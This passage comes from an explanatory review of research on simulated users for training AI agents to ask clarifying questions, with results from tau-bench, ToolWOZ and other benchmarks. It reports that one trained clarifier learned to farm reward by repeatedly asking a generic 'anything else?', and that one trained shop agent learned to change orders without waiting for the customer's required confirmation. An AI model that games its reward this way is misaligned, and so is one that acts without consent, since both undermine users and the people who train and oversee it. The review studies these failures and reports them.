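All the people talked to the same agent. The researchers repeated the test for five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking stayed largely the same, but they had no human conversations with that agent for comparison.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined differences between groups of people, using 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated customer. Most groups had about 40 people. The US groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34, and the table shows the results for that age band. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's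 success rate with simulated customers and with people at each level of difficulty.

| Group, aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences between countries weren't statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, and it grew with age. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although only 22 people were in the latter group. The researchers recruited only White participants for one dialect and only Black participants for the other, so the results can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences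 between the groups.

In this study, simulated customers weren't always easier for the agent than real people. On the tasks that the agent never completed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Chance probably explains some of the first gap, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rate. If the agent could complete a task one time in ten, it would still have a 59% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the hardest group. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the 21-point gap on the tasks with a 60% simulated success rate.

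The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones to see who had caused each failure. Human customers caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, and the agent caused 24.5%. Simulated customers caused 40.0%, and the agent caused 48.9%. The researchers attributed the difference to ambiguity, misunderstandings and people carrying out only part of their instructions. A well-chosen question could rescue the task in those situations, which are less common in simulation. Some of them may come from the role-play, because real customers can misremember details such as an order number but have no instructions to misread.

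### Changing the prompt

Zhou and colleagues tried prompting a simulated user to behave more like a person, using GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They drew on the differences they had found and told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
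| Share of words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns that ask for clarification | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns that show emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The first three measures moved closer to those of people, and the other three moved further away. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, mostly because of lower scores for error reaction and for outcomes, where the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The score exaggerates the fall in error reaction, because a change in emotion from 1.3% to 0.7%, or six turns in a thousand, lowers the score for that count from 100 to 70. The rise in calibration error is not exaggerated in this way. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work, but listing the simulator's faults did not make it human-like.

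Seshadri and colleagues had similarly mixed results. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the calibration error for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but raised it for Nigerians and for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

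The most favourable evidence for prompting comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used one of nine assistants to work through a maths problem or write a document. They had GPT-4o play each person and checked whether the assistants that people rated highly also got high ratings in the simulated conversations. With a basic prompt that let the simulator reason before each message, the correlation between the human and simulated ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. With a profile of the person, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

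In maths, the best profile described how the person interacted, such as whether they asked for clarification and how long their messages were. It cut the average simulated message from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for real people. For documents, the best profile also included the person's background and preferences. It cut the average from 124 words to 58, compared with 33 for real people.

This result may not contradict that of the failed prompt, because the two experiments differ in what the simulator received and in what counted as success. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the real conversation that the simulator was about to imitate, so the simulator had information about that person's behaviour. The failed prompt gave GPT-5-mini one general description of how people behave, to use for every customer. Developers who train a model to ask questions don't have transcripts from its future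 users, but they could sample from old profiles, as Dou and colleagues did when they later compared 18 assistants.

A correlation also shows only that the ratings rise and fall together. If a simulated user rated every assistant exactly two points too high, the correlation would still be perfect. Simulated users can therefore show which of two assistants is better without accurately predicting how well either will do with people. The simulator also reproduced fewer of the person's interaction habits as the profiles included more information.

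### Models trained to be users

Another approach is to train a model on what real users write. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 of the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. GPT-4o summarised what each user was trying to do, and UserLM-8b learned to write the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would end the conversation.

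By the paper's measures, this simulated user behaves much more like people than GPT-4o does. Its opening messages are as varied as people's. 2.7% of its wording overlaps with the summary of its goal, compared with 1.7% for people and 7.7% for GPT-4o, which suggests it reveals the goal gradually and in its own words. It is also far better than GPT-4o at ending a conversation when a person would.

Yet UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. The other three models in the comparison that were fine-tuned to act as users or sound human scored 67.2, 59.8 and 46.9, so none came close to the best general-purpose models. The lowest score went to a version of HumanLM. Wu, Choi and colleagues (*HumanLM*, 2026) developed it because they thought imitating users' wording was the wrong goal. Their method rewards a model for working out a person's beliefs, goals, emotions and stance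 before it writes the reply. They also tested UserLM-8b on chat logs, where it again did badly.

| Test | What the simulated user has to match | Result for UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Naous and colleagues | How chat users in general phrase, spread out and end their requests | Closer to people than GPT-4o |
| Zhou and colleagues | How people act, succeed and rate the agent in an assigned customer-service task | 62.0, against 71.2 for GPT-4o |
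| Wu and colleagues | The content of one particular person's next message | 2.47, against 6.08 for HumanLM |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a model can write like a typical user without predicting what a given user will say next. The tasks also differ. Naous and colleagues deliberately trained UserLM-8b on brief summaries, since a model given a fully specified goal tends to repeat its contents. τ-bench's instructions are detailed, which may be why UserLM-8b recited so many identifiers. It sometimes even introduced itself as the customer-service agent. HumanLM probably scored low for a similar reason, since the version tested, judging by its name, was trained on Reddit users' opinions about other people's problems. It did better on Reddit posts. When 111 people wrote a reply to a post and compared it with three simulated ones, HumanLM's was the most similar in 41.4%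 of cases, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the alternatives.

The HumanLM team had first tried to avoid collecting real data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe training one model on 10,000 replies written by a language model and another on about 10,000 written by people, with the same algorithm and computing power. The reward, which measured how similar the model's reply was to the original, rose steadily on the synthetic replies and hardly moved on the real ones. They also found that Qwen3-8B, without this training, could predict the synthetic replies about as easily as its own output, even though a different model had written them. Human replies were much more varied and harder to predict.

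They conclude that improvements on synthetic data may not transfer to real users, but they don't report testing the model trained on synthetic replies against real ones. The experiment directly shows that the same method made progress on synthetic replies but not on real ones. Human replies may be too unpredictable for any model to match closely. The choice of reward also matters, because in the later HumanLM experiments the same algorithm made some progress on real replies once a judge model scored their content.

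An assistant's lower score with a simulated user does not by itself show that the simulator is more realistic. On 65 maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o's score as an assistant fell from 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user to 57.4% with UserLM-8b, and Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as the more realistic estimate. But UserLM-8b conveyed less of the necessary information and far more often added its own demands, such as naming a function "rabbit". A program that meets such a demand might fail a test written for the original task. No people attempted the 65 tasks, so nobody knows which score is closer to what they would get. On τ-bench, where people did take part, the agent succeeded less often with each of the four specially trained simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following their own instructions.

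## What models learn from a simulated user, and whether harder ones help

A model that trains with an unrealistic simulated user can learn to ask questions that work only with that user. This happened in the early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, where a model learned to earn its reward by asking whether the user had anything to add.

### A reward for "anything else?"

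The model was a small "clarifier" that worked alongside a customer-service agent on τ-bench. After each step the agent took, such as looking up an order, the clarifier either asked the simulated customer a question or stayed silent. Its reward depended on how much the customer's reply helped it predict the customer's hidden goal.

To calculate the reward, the researchers write the goal out as a text, G, which is L tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The clarifier estimates how probable that text is, first from the conversation so far (x), then from the conversation plus the question (Q) and the reply (A). The reward is the rise in the average log probability per token:

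$$R = \frac{1}{L}\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \frac{1}{L}\log P(G \mid x)$$

In one example, a customer called Olivia Lopez wants to exchange black synthetic trainers for grey leather ones in a larger size, using a particular gift card. Before any question, the average is −3.26, and staying silent earns a reward of exactly 0. If the clarifier asks her to confirm that she still wants the grey pair, she says yes and repeats what she has already said. The average falls to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. If the clarifier asks how she would like to pay, she gives the gift card number and the average rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. Each token of the goal is then about 1.9 times as probable as before, on a geometric average.

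The formula rewards the clarifier whenever a reply contains a new piece of the goal, no matter how specific the question was. The standard simulated customer has instructions to reveal its goal gradually, and it tended to treat "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next piece. If that question had led Olivia to volunteer the gift card number, the clarifier would have earned roughly the same reward as for asking about payment, without having to work out that the payment method was missing. It could then have repeated the question to get the next piece. A specific question earns a reward only if it asks about something that is missing, so the generic one was safer, and the clarifier quickly converged on it. According to the paper, this habit produced unnatural loops and failed in more complex situations that required precise details, though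 the paper gives no figures for this.

The fix was a stricter prompt for the simulated customer. The customer now answers a broad question with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the clarifier to be more specific. These replies contain nothing new about the goal, so a broad question gets about as little reward as the request for confirmation did.

After training with the strict customer, the clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger untrained model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task, and the agents' average success rate was 23.0%. The trained clarifier's gain looks small partly because missing information wasn't the agents' main problem. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier, 17.8% with the trained one, and only 18.0% when the customer explained everything at the start.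 These tests used the standard, cooperative customer, however, so the results don't show how the clarifier would do with someone who is harder to question.

The strict customer isn't entirely realistic either. When a shop assistant asks "Anything else?", a real customer may well forget about the gift card and say no, but sometimes they will mention something the assistant would never have thought to ask about. A model that trains only with the strict customer learns that broad questions never work.

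### When the simulated user gives a wrong answer

A specific question also helps little if the simulated user answers it incorrectly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to answer questions, some of them ambiguous, about financial tables. For example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can ask which year the user means, and a simulated user replies, with the intended year given in its instructions.

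Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much its answer helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct final answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply blanked out. The difference between the two log probabilities is the score, which Li and colleagues limit to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply by 0.3. They keep the copy frozen so that the scoring doesn't drift as the policy changes. When they let the model in training do its own scoring, the quality of its answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607. (This is an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one, from 0 to 1.)

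The reward has two other parts. The first is the F1 score of the model's final answer. The second depends on whether the question was labeled ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

Suppose the user means 2019, and the frozen copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.3 without the reply. If the simulated user says "2019", the probability might rise to 0.9, and the score is 0.3 × ln(0.9/0.3) = 0.33. If it wrongly says "2018", the probability might fall to 0.05. The log ratio is then −1.79, which the limit turns into −0.5, for a score of −0.15. The model also gives the figure for the wrong year and loses the marks for its final answer. With these invented probabilities, the rewards are:

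| What happens | Final answer | Score for the question | Bonus or penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks, user says 2019 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Model asks, user says 2018 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Model guesses one of the two years | 0.5 on average | none | −0.30 | 0.20 |

The model asked the same good question in the first two rows, but in the second it would have done slightly better to guess. With a simulated user who is always right, asking beats guessing by 1.43. With one who is right one time in eight, asking averages 0.34 and beats guessing by only about 0.14, so the model has much less reason to learn to ask. (The actual algorithm rescales the score for the question separately before combining it with the rest, so these sums only illustrate the direction.)

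Li and colleagues tried three simulated users with the same instructions:

| Simulated user | F1, all questions | F1 after asking | Ambiguous questions the model asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 0.752 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46% |

They then checked the replies in eight ambiguous cases by hand. The 7B model's replies matched the hidden intent in all eight, while the 3B model's matched in only one. When asked which expense the user meant, the 3B model replied "Research and development", although the instructions specified selling and administrative costs.

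Eight cases are enough to show that the 3B model was much less reliable, but too few to show by how much, since one in eight is compatible with a true rate of up to about a half. Each result also comes from a single training run. If the 3B model also answered the policy's questions during the test, some of the fall in F1 comes from wrong answers there rather than from what the policy learned. The drop in how often the policy asked is better evidence of an effect on training, because the policy decides whether to ask before it receives any answer.

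The 7B result suggests that developers can use a cheap simulated user if it reports its instructions accurately. But people also give wrong answers, and a reward like this one would then penalise the question in the same way.

### Replies that get lost

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users who give correct answers, but the agent may receive only part of them. A program splits each reply into sentences and replaces each sentence, with a fixed probability, with the marker "[inaudible]". It never masks the opening message. In one example, a customer says they want to return a water bottle, gives the order number, and asks for a refund to their credit card. The agent receives "[inaudible]" in place of the sentence with the order number. The simulated customer's own record still shows the complete message, including the number.

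Bao and colleagues chose masking because it changes only one thing. Telling the simulated user to be vaguer might also have changed what it wanted or how it behaved. They had also tried replacing a larger simulator with a smaller one. After four passes through the training tasks, each policy did better with the simulator it had trained with, but after eight this pattern had disappeared. None of the differences clearly exceeded the noise.

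They trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, with masking rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and tested each policy at all three rates. They also trained policies on a mixture of the three rates and on a rate that rose gradually from 0 to 0.4. The tasks came from the shop section of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and from ToolWOZ, in which the agent books restaurants, hotels and trains. The table gives the success rates of the 4B model in per cent.

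| Masking in training | τ²-bench, tested at 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | ToolWOZ, tested at 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| 0 | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 0.2 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 0.4 | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Mixture of all three | 51.0 | 44.1 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
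| Rising from 0 to 0.4 | 52.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 75.4 |

Masking hurts every policy. The one trained with complete replies loses 12.7 points on τ²-bench and 10.9 on ToolWOZ when the masking rate rises from 0 to 0.4. Training with masked replies hardly reduced this loss. At a rate of 0.4 on τ²-bench, the policies trained with masking score between 39.2 and 43.1, compared with 41.2 for the one trained with complete replies. On ToolWOZ, the best of them is 3.2 points ahead, but three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points.

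The 2B model produced the two results most favourable to masked training. On ToolWOZ, the policy trained at a masking rate of 0.2 beat the one trained without masking by 5.7 points when both were tested at that rate. This was the only advantage larger than two standard errors, but it is no larger than the difference between identical runs. On τ²-bench, the policy trained at 0.4 led by 5.6 points when tested at the same rate, but the tests there were noisier.

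These results are stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The τ²-bench test has only 34 tasks, each attempted three times, so a real improvement of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. There is better evidence that masking at a fixed rate harmed the 4B model on τ²-bench. Bao and colleagues compared the two fixed-rate policies with the unmasked one at four stages of training and all three test rates. The fixed-rate policies scored lower in 22 of the 24 comparisons, by 7.2 points on average.

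### Asking five times as often

An agent that has missed part of a reply can ask the user to repeat it. To encourage this on ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues added a warning to the agent's prompt that the customer's replies might be incomplete. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked reply. At a masking rate of 0.4, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the model trained with complete replies. Both changes are within the noise, while training added 16.8 points.

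To find out what would have helped, they stopped 150 ToolWOZ conversations at a point where masking appeared to have removed a detail the task needed. They then continued each conversation four times under each of several conditions. In the baseline condition, the reply stayed masked.

| Change to the conversation | Gain in reward (points) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the complete reply | 11.0 | 100% |
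| Make the agent ask once for a repeat, at that point | 4.5 | 41% |
| Make the agent ask whenever anything is masked | 1.3 | 12% |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 | 14% |

Asking once at the right moment helped more than asking habitually, and a list of the missing details helped surprisingly little. But an audit found faults in the script that chose the 150 conversations. In 39 of them, masking hadn't removed any detail that the booking required, and six more had partly wrong labels. Asking once recovered only 25% of the possible gain in the 105 correct cases, but 94% in the 39, perhaps because the customer had stated a preference or search criterion that the script didn't count. The effect behind the conclusion that one question beats many is therefore smaller than the table suggests, and Bao and colleagues don't give audited figures for the last two rows.

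On τ²-bench, the agents already asked for the obvious things. In training conversations with a masking rate of 0.4, the agent asked for a hidden order number, address or other identifier 76% of the time. It eventually obtained 94% of the hidden identifiers, mostly because the customer restated them. This took 1.4 extra turns and did not reduce success. In the 2.8% of conversations where an identifier never reached the agent, success was 28.9 points lower. Lost identifiers therefore explain only about 0.8 points (2.8% × 28.9) of the 12.7-point drop.

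Another habit, going ahead without the customer's confirmation, may explain some of the rest. The shop's agent is supposed to get confirmation before it changes an order, but the reward in training depends only on the final state of the database. When a mask hid the customer's "yes", the untrained 4B model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18%. After training with complete replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. It had learned that waiting for an answer made no difference, presumably because simulated customers nearly always said yes. If a real customer had said "no", the agent would have changed the order anyway.

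### Giving credit to the right turn

Bao and colleagues first tried to reward better questions directly. They added a bonus of 0.1 for any attempt to repair a gap, such as asking for missing information, but success didn't improve and the agent didn't attempt more repairs. As with "anything else?", some of the reward went to the wrong questions, with 36% of bonuses given for routine questions the agent asked after the opening message. A narrower bonus, for recovering a detail that a mask had hidden, came up too rarely for the agent to learn anything from it.

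Changing how the algorithm assigns credit did help. The standard algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and gives every turn of an attempt the same credit. If a booking fails because the customer's date got lost, the algorithm discourages all the agent's turns, including a good question about the date. The wrong answers in CIGAsk caused a similar problem.

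The new method, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), compares turns that different attempts took in the same situation. Before each action, the agent writes a note, hidden from the user, about what the task needs, what is still missing and how it has tried to fill the gap. A program reduces the note to a short label that records the pending task, which details the agent knows (but not their values), and how its last search or booking attempt turned out. If at least three of the eight attempts at a task reach the same label, the program compares how they continued.

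In an example adapted from the paper, four of eight attempts at a restaurant booking succeed. Three attempts reach a point where the agent has search results and knows the area, the type of food and the number of people, but not the day.

| What the agent does next | Outcome | Credit under GRPO | Extra credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | Books 3 turns later | +1.00 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
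| Tries to book without the day | Fails | −1.00 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| Asks for the day | Books 5 turns later | +1.00 | +0.46 | +1.46 |

To calculate the extra credit, the program multiplies each result by 0.95 for every turn that remains, which gives 0.86, 0 and 0.77. It then subtracts their average (0.54) and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards over all eight attempts (0.5). This doubles the penalty for the turn that skipped the question. The method works even if the label is wrong, as long as attempts in the same situation produce the same label.

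The following ToolWOZ results are all from tests with a masking rate of 0.4.

| Method and masking in training | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 0 | 63.7% | 74.6% |
| GRPO, 0.4 | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| STAGPO, 0 | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| STAGPO, 0.4 | 76.8% | 81.5% |

The 72.0% comes from a separate run, from which Bao and colleagues used validation tasks to pick the best of several saved versions. Their original run under the same masking scored 62.1%, so the apparent gain from 63.7% to 72.0% isn't evidence that masked training helps.

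They conclude that STAGPO makes training with masked replies useful, but the table supports this only weakly. With STAGPO, training with masked rather than complete replies adds 3.9 points for the 2B model and 0.7 for the 4B model. Most of the improvement comes from better credit assignment, which also helps a policy trained only with complete replies. The comparison between attempts matters more than the notes. When the 2B model wrote the same notes but trained with GRPO, it scored 60.1%, compared with 62.5% without the notes. The run with notes had the same short warm-up as STAGPO, on the model's own successful conversations.

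On τ²-bench, STAGPO also scored highest at a masking rate of 0.4. For the 4B model, it was only a point ahead of GRPO with mixed masking. The 2B model scored 40.6% with STAGPO and 24.0% with GRPO, but it scored 30.7% with no training, so GRPO had made it worse. STAGPO's reward on this benchmark also gave partial credit to failed attempts.

### A lost reply is not a vague request

In all these experiments, the user had said what the agent needed to know, but the information was lost before it reached the agent. The agent sees "[inaudible]", so it knows that something is missing and roughly where, and the user can repeat the sentence. A person who writes "Can you book us a table somewhere nice?" leaves no such marker and may not have decided on a price. The failure of masked training is therefore weak evidence about training with vague requests. Bao and colleagues list omissions without a marker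 as future work.

The masks are also random. The program chooses which sentences to hide using the task, the turn and the sentence's position, regardless of what the agent asked. A precise question is as likely to lose its answer as a careless one, so the agent learns little from the masks about how to ask. It can, however, get the user to say more. When replies were complete, customers produced 28.7 sentences per conversation for the 4B policy trained on τ²-bench with masking at 0.4, and 19.1 for the policy trained without masks. The extra sentences did not take more turns.

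The strict customer from the first experiment is difficult in a more instructive way, because it gives information only when the model asks a specific question. A harder simulated user may help when the difficulty depends on what the model asks, but not when it is just noise. This is still a guess, because nobody has compared the two kinds of difficulty in the same experiment.

### The case for varied users

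Another option is to make simulated users differ from one another. Robotics researchers do something similar when they train a robot in many simulations with different weights and amounts of friction, hoping the real world will fall within the range. A model trained with many types of user also has to learn to identify which type it is dealing with. The approach works only if the simulated variety covers the ways real users differ.

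Sun and colleagues built their training method, PPP (productive, proactive and personalized), around such variety. Their vague software tasks average 11 words, compared with 194 for the originals. The simulated user has one of 12 stated preferences about questions. Some users want a single short question, some want at least three, and some want none. Others answer only at the beginning, or only if the agent offers options, and one has no technical knowledge and says "I don't know" to anything technical. The reward combines success with penalties for asking questions that are hard to answer and for ignoring the user's preference.

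In tests with vague software tasks, the trained agent respected the user's preference in 89% of the cases where it asked something, up from 69% before training. When the agent was trained without the reward for preferences, the figure fell to 47%. Training an agent only to finish the task can make it worse at adapting to users, even when the users vary.

Sun and colleagues also tested the agent with eight preferences that it hadn't met in training, and its scores improved on those too. But seven of the eight concern only the form of the question, such as writing it in Italian, in capital letters or without commas, or including a joke. The eighth requires the agent to quote some code or text. Following such rules is useful, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would cope with people who don't know the answer or who change their minds.

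The agent's results were also fairly stable with other simulated users. It trained with GPT-5-nano as the user, and its F1 score for finding the right parts of the code was 56.3 with that model and between 54.7 and 58.1 with four other OpenAI models. But all five are general-purpose models playing users, so they may well be unrealistic in the same ways.

Suh and colleagues show how misleading such a test can be. They trained four assistants, each with a different simulated user. The one whose gains in simulation didn't carry over to people was trained with a plain role-playing model. The second simulated user began with a real ChatGPT user's message and role-played the rest, the third had varied personas, and the fourth was a model fine-tuned on real ChatGPT users' messages. The researchers tested every assistant with the plain role-player and with a new simulator fine-tuned on conversations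 from a different period. They also used WildBench, in which judge models rate the assistant's next reply in real conversations.

| Simulated user in training | Score with plain role-player | Score with new fine-tuned simulator | Wins against untrained assistant on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 61.1 | |
| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real first message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9% |
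| Role-player with personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4% |

The four trained assistants score almost the same when tested with the plain role-player, but up to ten points apart when tested with the fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues would have missed most of this difference if they had tested only with role-playing models, as Sun and colleagues did.

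Personas seem to help a little. On WildBench, the assistant trained with personas won 51% of direct comparisons against the one trained with real first messages, which is no better than chance. It scored about two points higher with the new fine-tuned simulator. A larger fine-tuned simulator brought a significant improvement, but a larger role-playing model did not. WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator, because the benchmark's conversations come from the same collection as the training messages.

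The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was also the only one that people clearly preferred. Participants writing a blog post, a story or a personal statement chose its replies over the untrained assistant's 58% of the time, and over those of the assistant trained with the plain role-player 57% of the time. Suh and colleagues didn't test the persona assistant on people. Their study also doesn't separate realism from difficulty, because the fine-tuned simulator was both more like real users and harder to please (even the untrained assistant scored lower with it). They measured the quality of replies in general, not of clarifying questions.

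In PPP's test with people, 33 programmers completed 300 sessions and rated the trained agent 3.75 overall on average, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. This shows that something in the training helped, but not that it was the variety of simulated users, because no agent in the study had trained with just one type of user. Participants also complained that some of the agent's questions were too general or repetitive, and that it sometimes kept returning to the same point when they couldn't supply a detail.

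## Whether the decision to ask carries over

Knowing whether to ask is a separate skill from knowing what to ask. The request "Book a table for four at Rosa's on Friday 12 June at 7.30 pm" is complete, and a model that asks about the occasion wastes the user's time. A model trained only on tasks with details deleted never sees a complete request, so asking at least one question is nearly always right and the model never learns to ask none. Adding a penalty for each question only trains it to stop asking sooner.

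Some methods, such as CIGAsk, include complete requests in training and penalise the model for asking about them. But researchers choose the proportion of complete requests, and a model that asks at the right times with that proportion can ask far too often with a different one.

### The same detector with a different mix of requests

Suppose a model has learned to detect requests that need a question. It catches 90% of them, wrongly flags 20% of the rest, and asks one question whenever it flags a request. A useful question raises the score for that request by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every question, useful or not, costs the user the equivalent of 0.25. Here are the results for 100 requests, with invented numbers throughout:

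| | 80 requests need a question | 20 requests need a question |
|---|---|---|
| Useful questions | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Needless questions | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.2 × 80 = 16 |
| Share of questions that are useful | 72/76 = 95% | 18/34 = 53% |
| Total gain | 72 × 0.4 = 28.8 | 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 |
| Total cost | 76 × 0.25 = 19.0 | 34 × 0.25 = 8.5 |
| Value per request | +0.098 | −0.013 |

The model is the same in both columns, but in the second, users would be slightly better off if it never asked anything. A question is worth asking only if its chance of being useful exceeds 0.25/0.4, or 62.5%. If p is the share of requests that need a question, the value per request is:

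$$V(p) = 0.4 \times 0.9p - 0.25\big[0.9p + 0.2(1-p)\big] = 0.185p - 0.05$$

This is positive when p is above 27%. A model that asks about every request would get 0.4p − 0.25 instead. In a training set where every request needs a question (p = 1), it would get 0.150 and the detector would get 0.135. Training on such a set would therefore favour the model that always asks, although that model would lose 0.17 per request if only 20% of requests needed a question.

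Test results can mislead in the same way. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats asking as a yes-or-no prediction that the request is underspecified, and reports recall (the 90% in the example) and precision (the 95% or 53%). A precision of 95% on a benchmark where most requests are vague is weak evidence of similar precision in use. The false alarm rate is a better guide, but it can change too, for example if the model has learned to ask whenever a request is short on detail. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), HiL-Bench is one benchmark that penalises agents for asking too much as well as for failing to ask.

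### Why nobody knows the real share

Several studies have estimated the share of natural requests that are underspecified, with results from just over half to more than three-quarters. These figures can't be used for p, because context or a sensible default can make a question unnecessary. A phone that knows its location can answer "When does the pharmacy close?" without asking which branch or which day.

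A stricter definition comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, who compare what happens when the model asks with what happens when it doesn't. They start from one point in a conversation, h, and let the model continue several times after asking about a detail z and several times without that question. In the second case, the model may still ask something of its own accord. The value of the question is the difference in average success, after subtracting any cost of asking:

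$$g(h, z) = Q(h, z) - V(h)$$

Here Q is the expected result after asking and V is the expected result of going ahead. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers may reveal a lot about them, but g is zero because the answer can't change the choice. Asking when they need to arrive can change the choice.

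By this definition, whether a request needs a question depends on both the request and the model. Asking helps less if the model can look up the missing detail, and not at all if it ignores the answer. Huang and colleagues therefore keep re-estimating the value of asking as the model trains. A small second model learns to predict g, and in use the main model asks only if the prediction is above zero. With Qwen3-4B, the method had the highest average score in all ten of their test settings. One of these measured how accurately the model judged whether a request was underspecified, and there the method beat the best alternative by 6.5 percentage points.

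The comparison requires the same user, with the same goal, to have the conversation both with and without the question, which is easy in simulation but impossible with a real person. A developer could withhold the question from a random half of users and compare the two groups. But this would show only the average effect of asking, and the developer would still have no answer key for judging which conversations succeeded.

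### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Unlike a model that always asks, untrained models ask too rarely. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of Google queries in which annotators have marked the ambiguous ones. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. The models first answered the questions, then separately judged whether each one was ambiguous. The table shows results for five of the models when they were given no supporting documents.

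| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

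Su and Cardie conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous but don't show it, and they suggest that training rewards direct answers. The gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking for clarification is large, but part of it comes from the set-up, because the models were instructed to answer directly.

Saying that GPT-4o knew which queries were ambiguous is generous, because it called most of the clear ones ambiguous too. If it had asked a clarifying question every time it judged a query ambiguous, 64% of its questions would have been about ambiguous queries, compared with 57.5% if it had asked about all 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have reached 71%. The judging prompt may have encouraged false alarms, since it defines a query as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, periods or contexts, which is true of many queries. Making these models more willing to ask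 would therefore have produced many needless questions.

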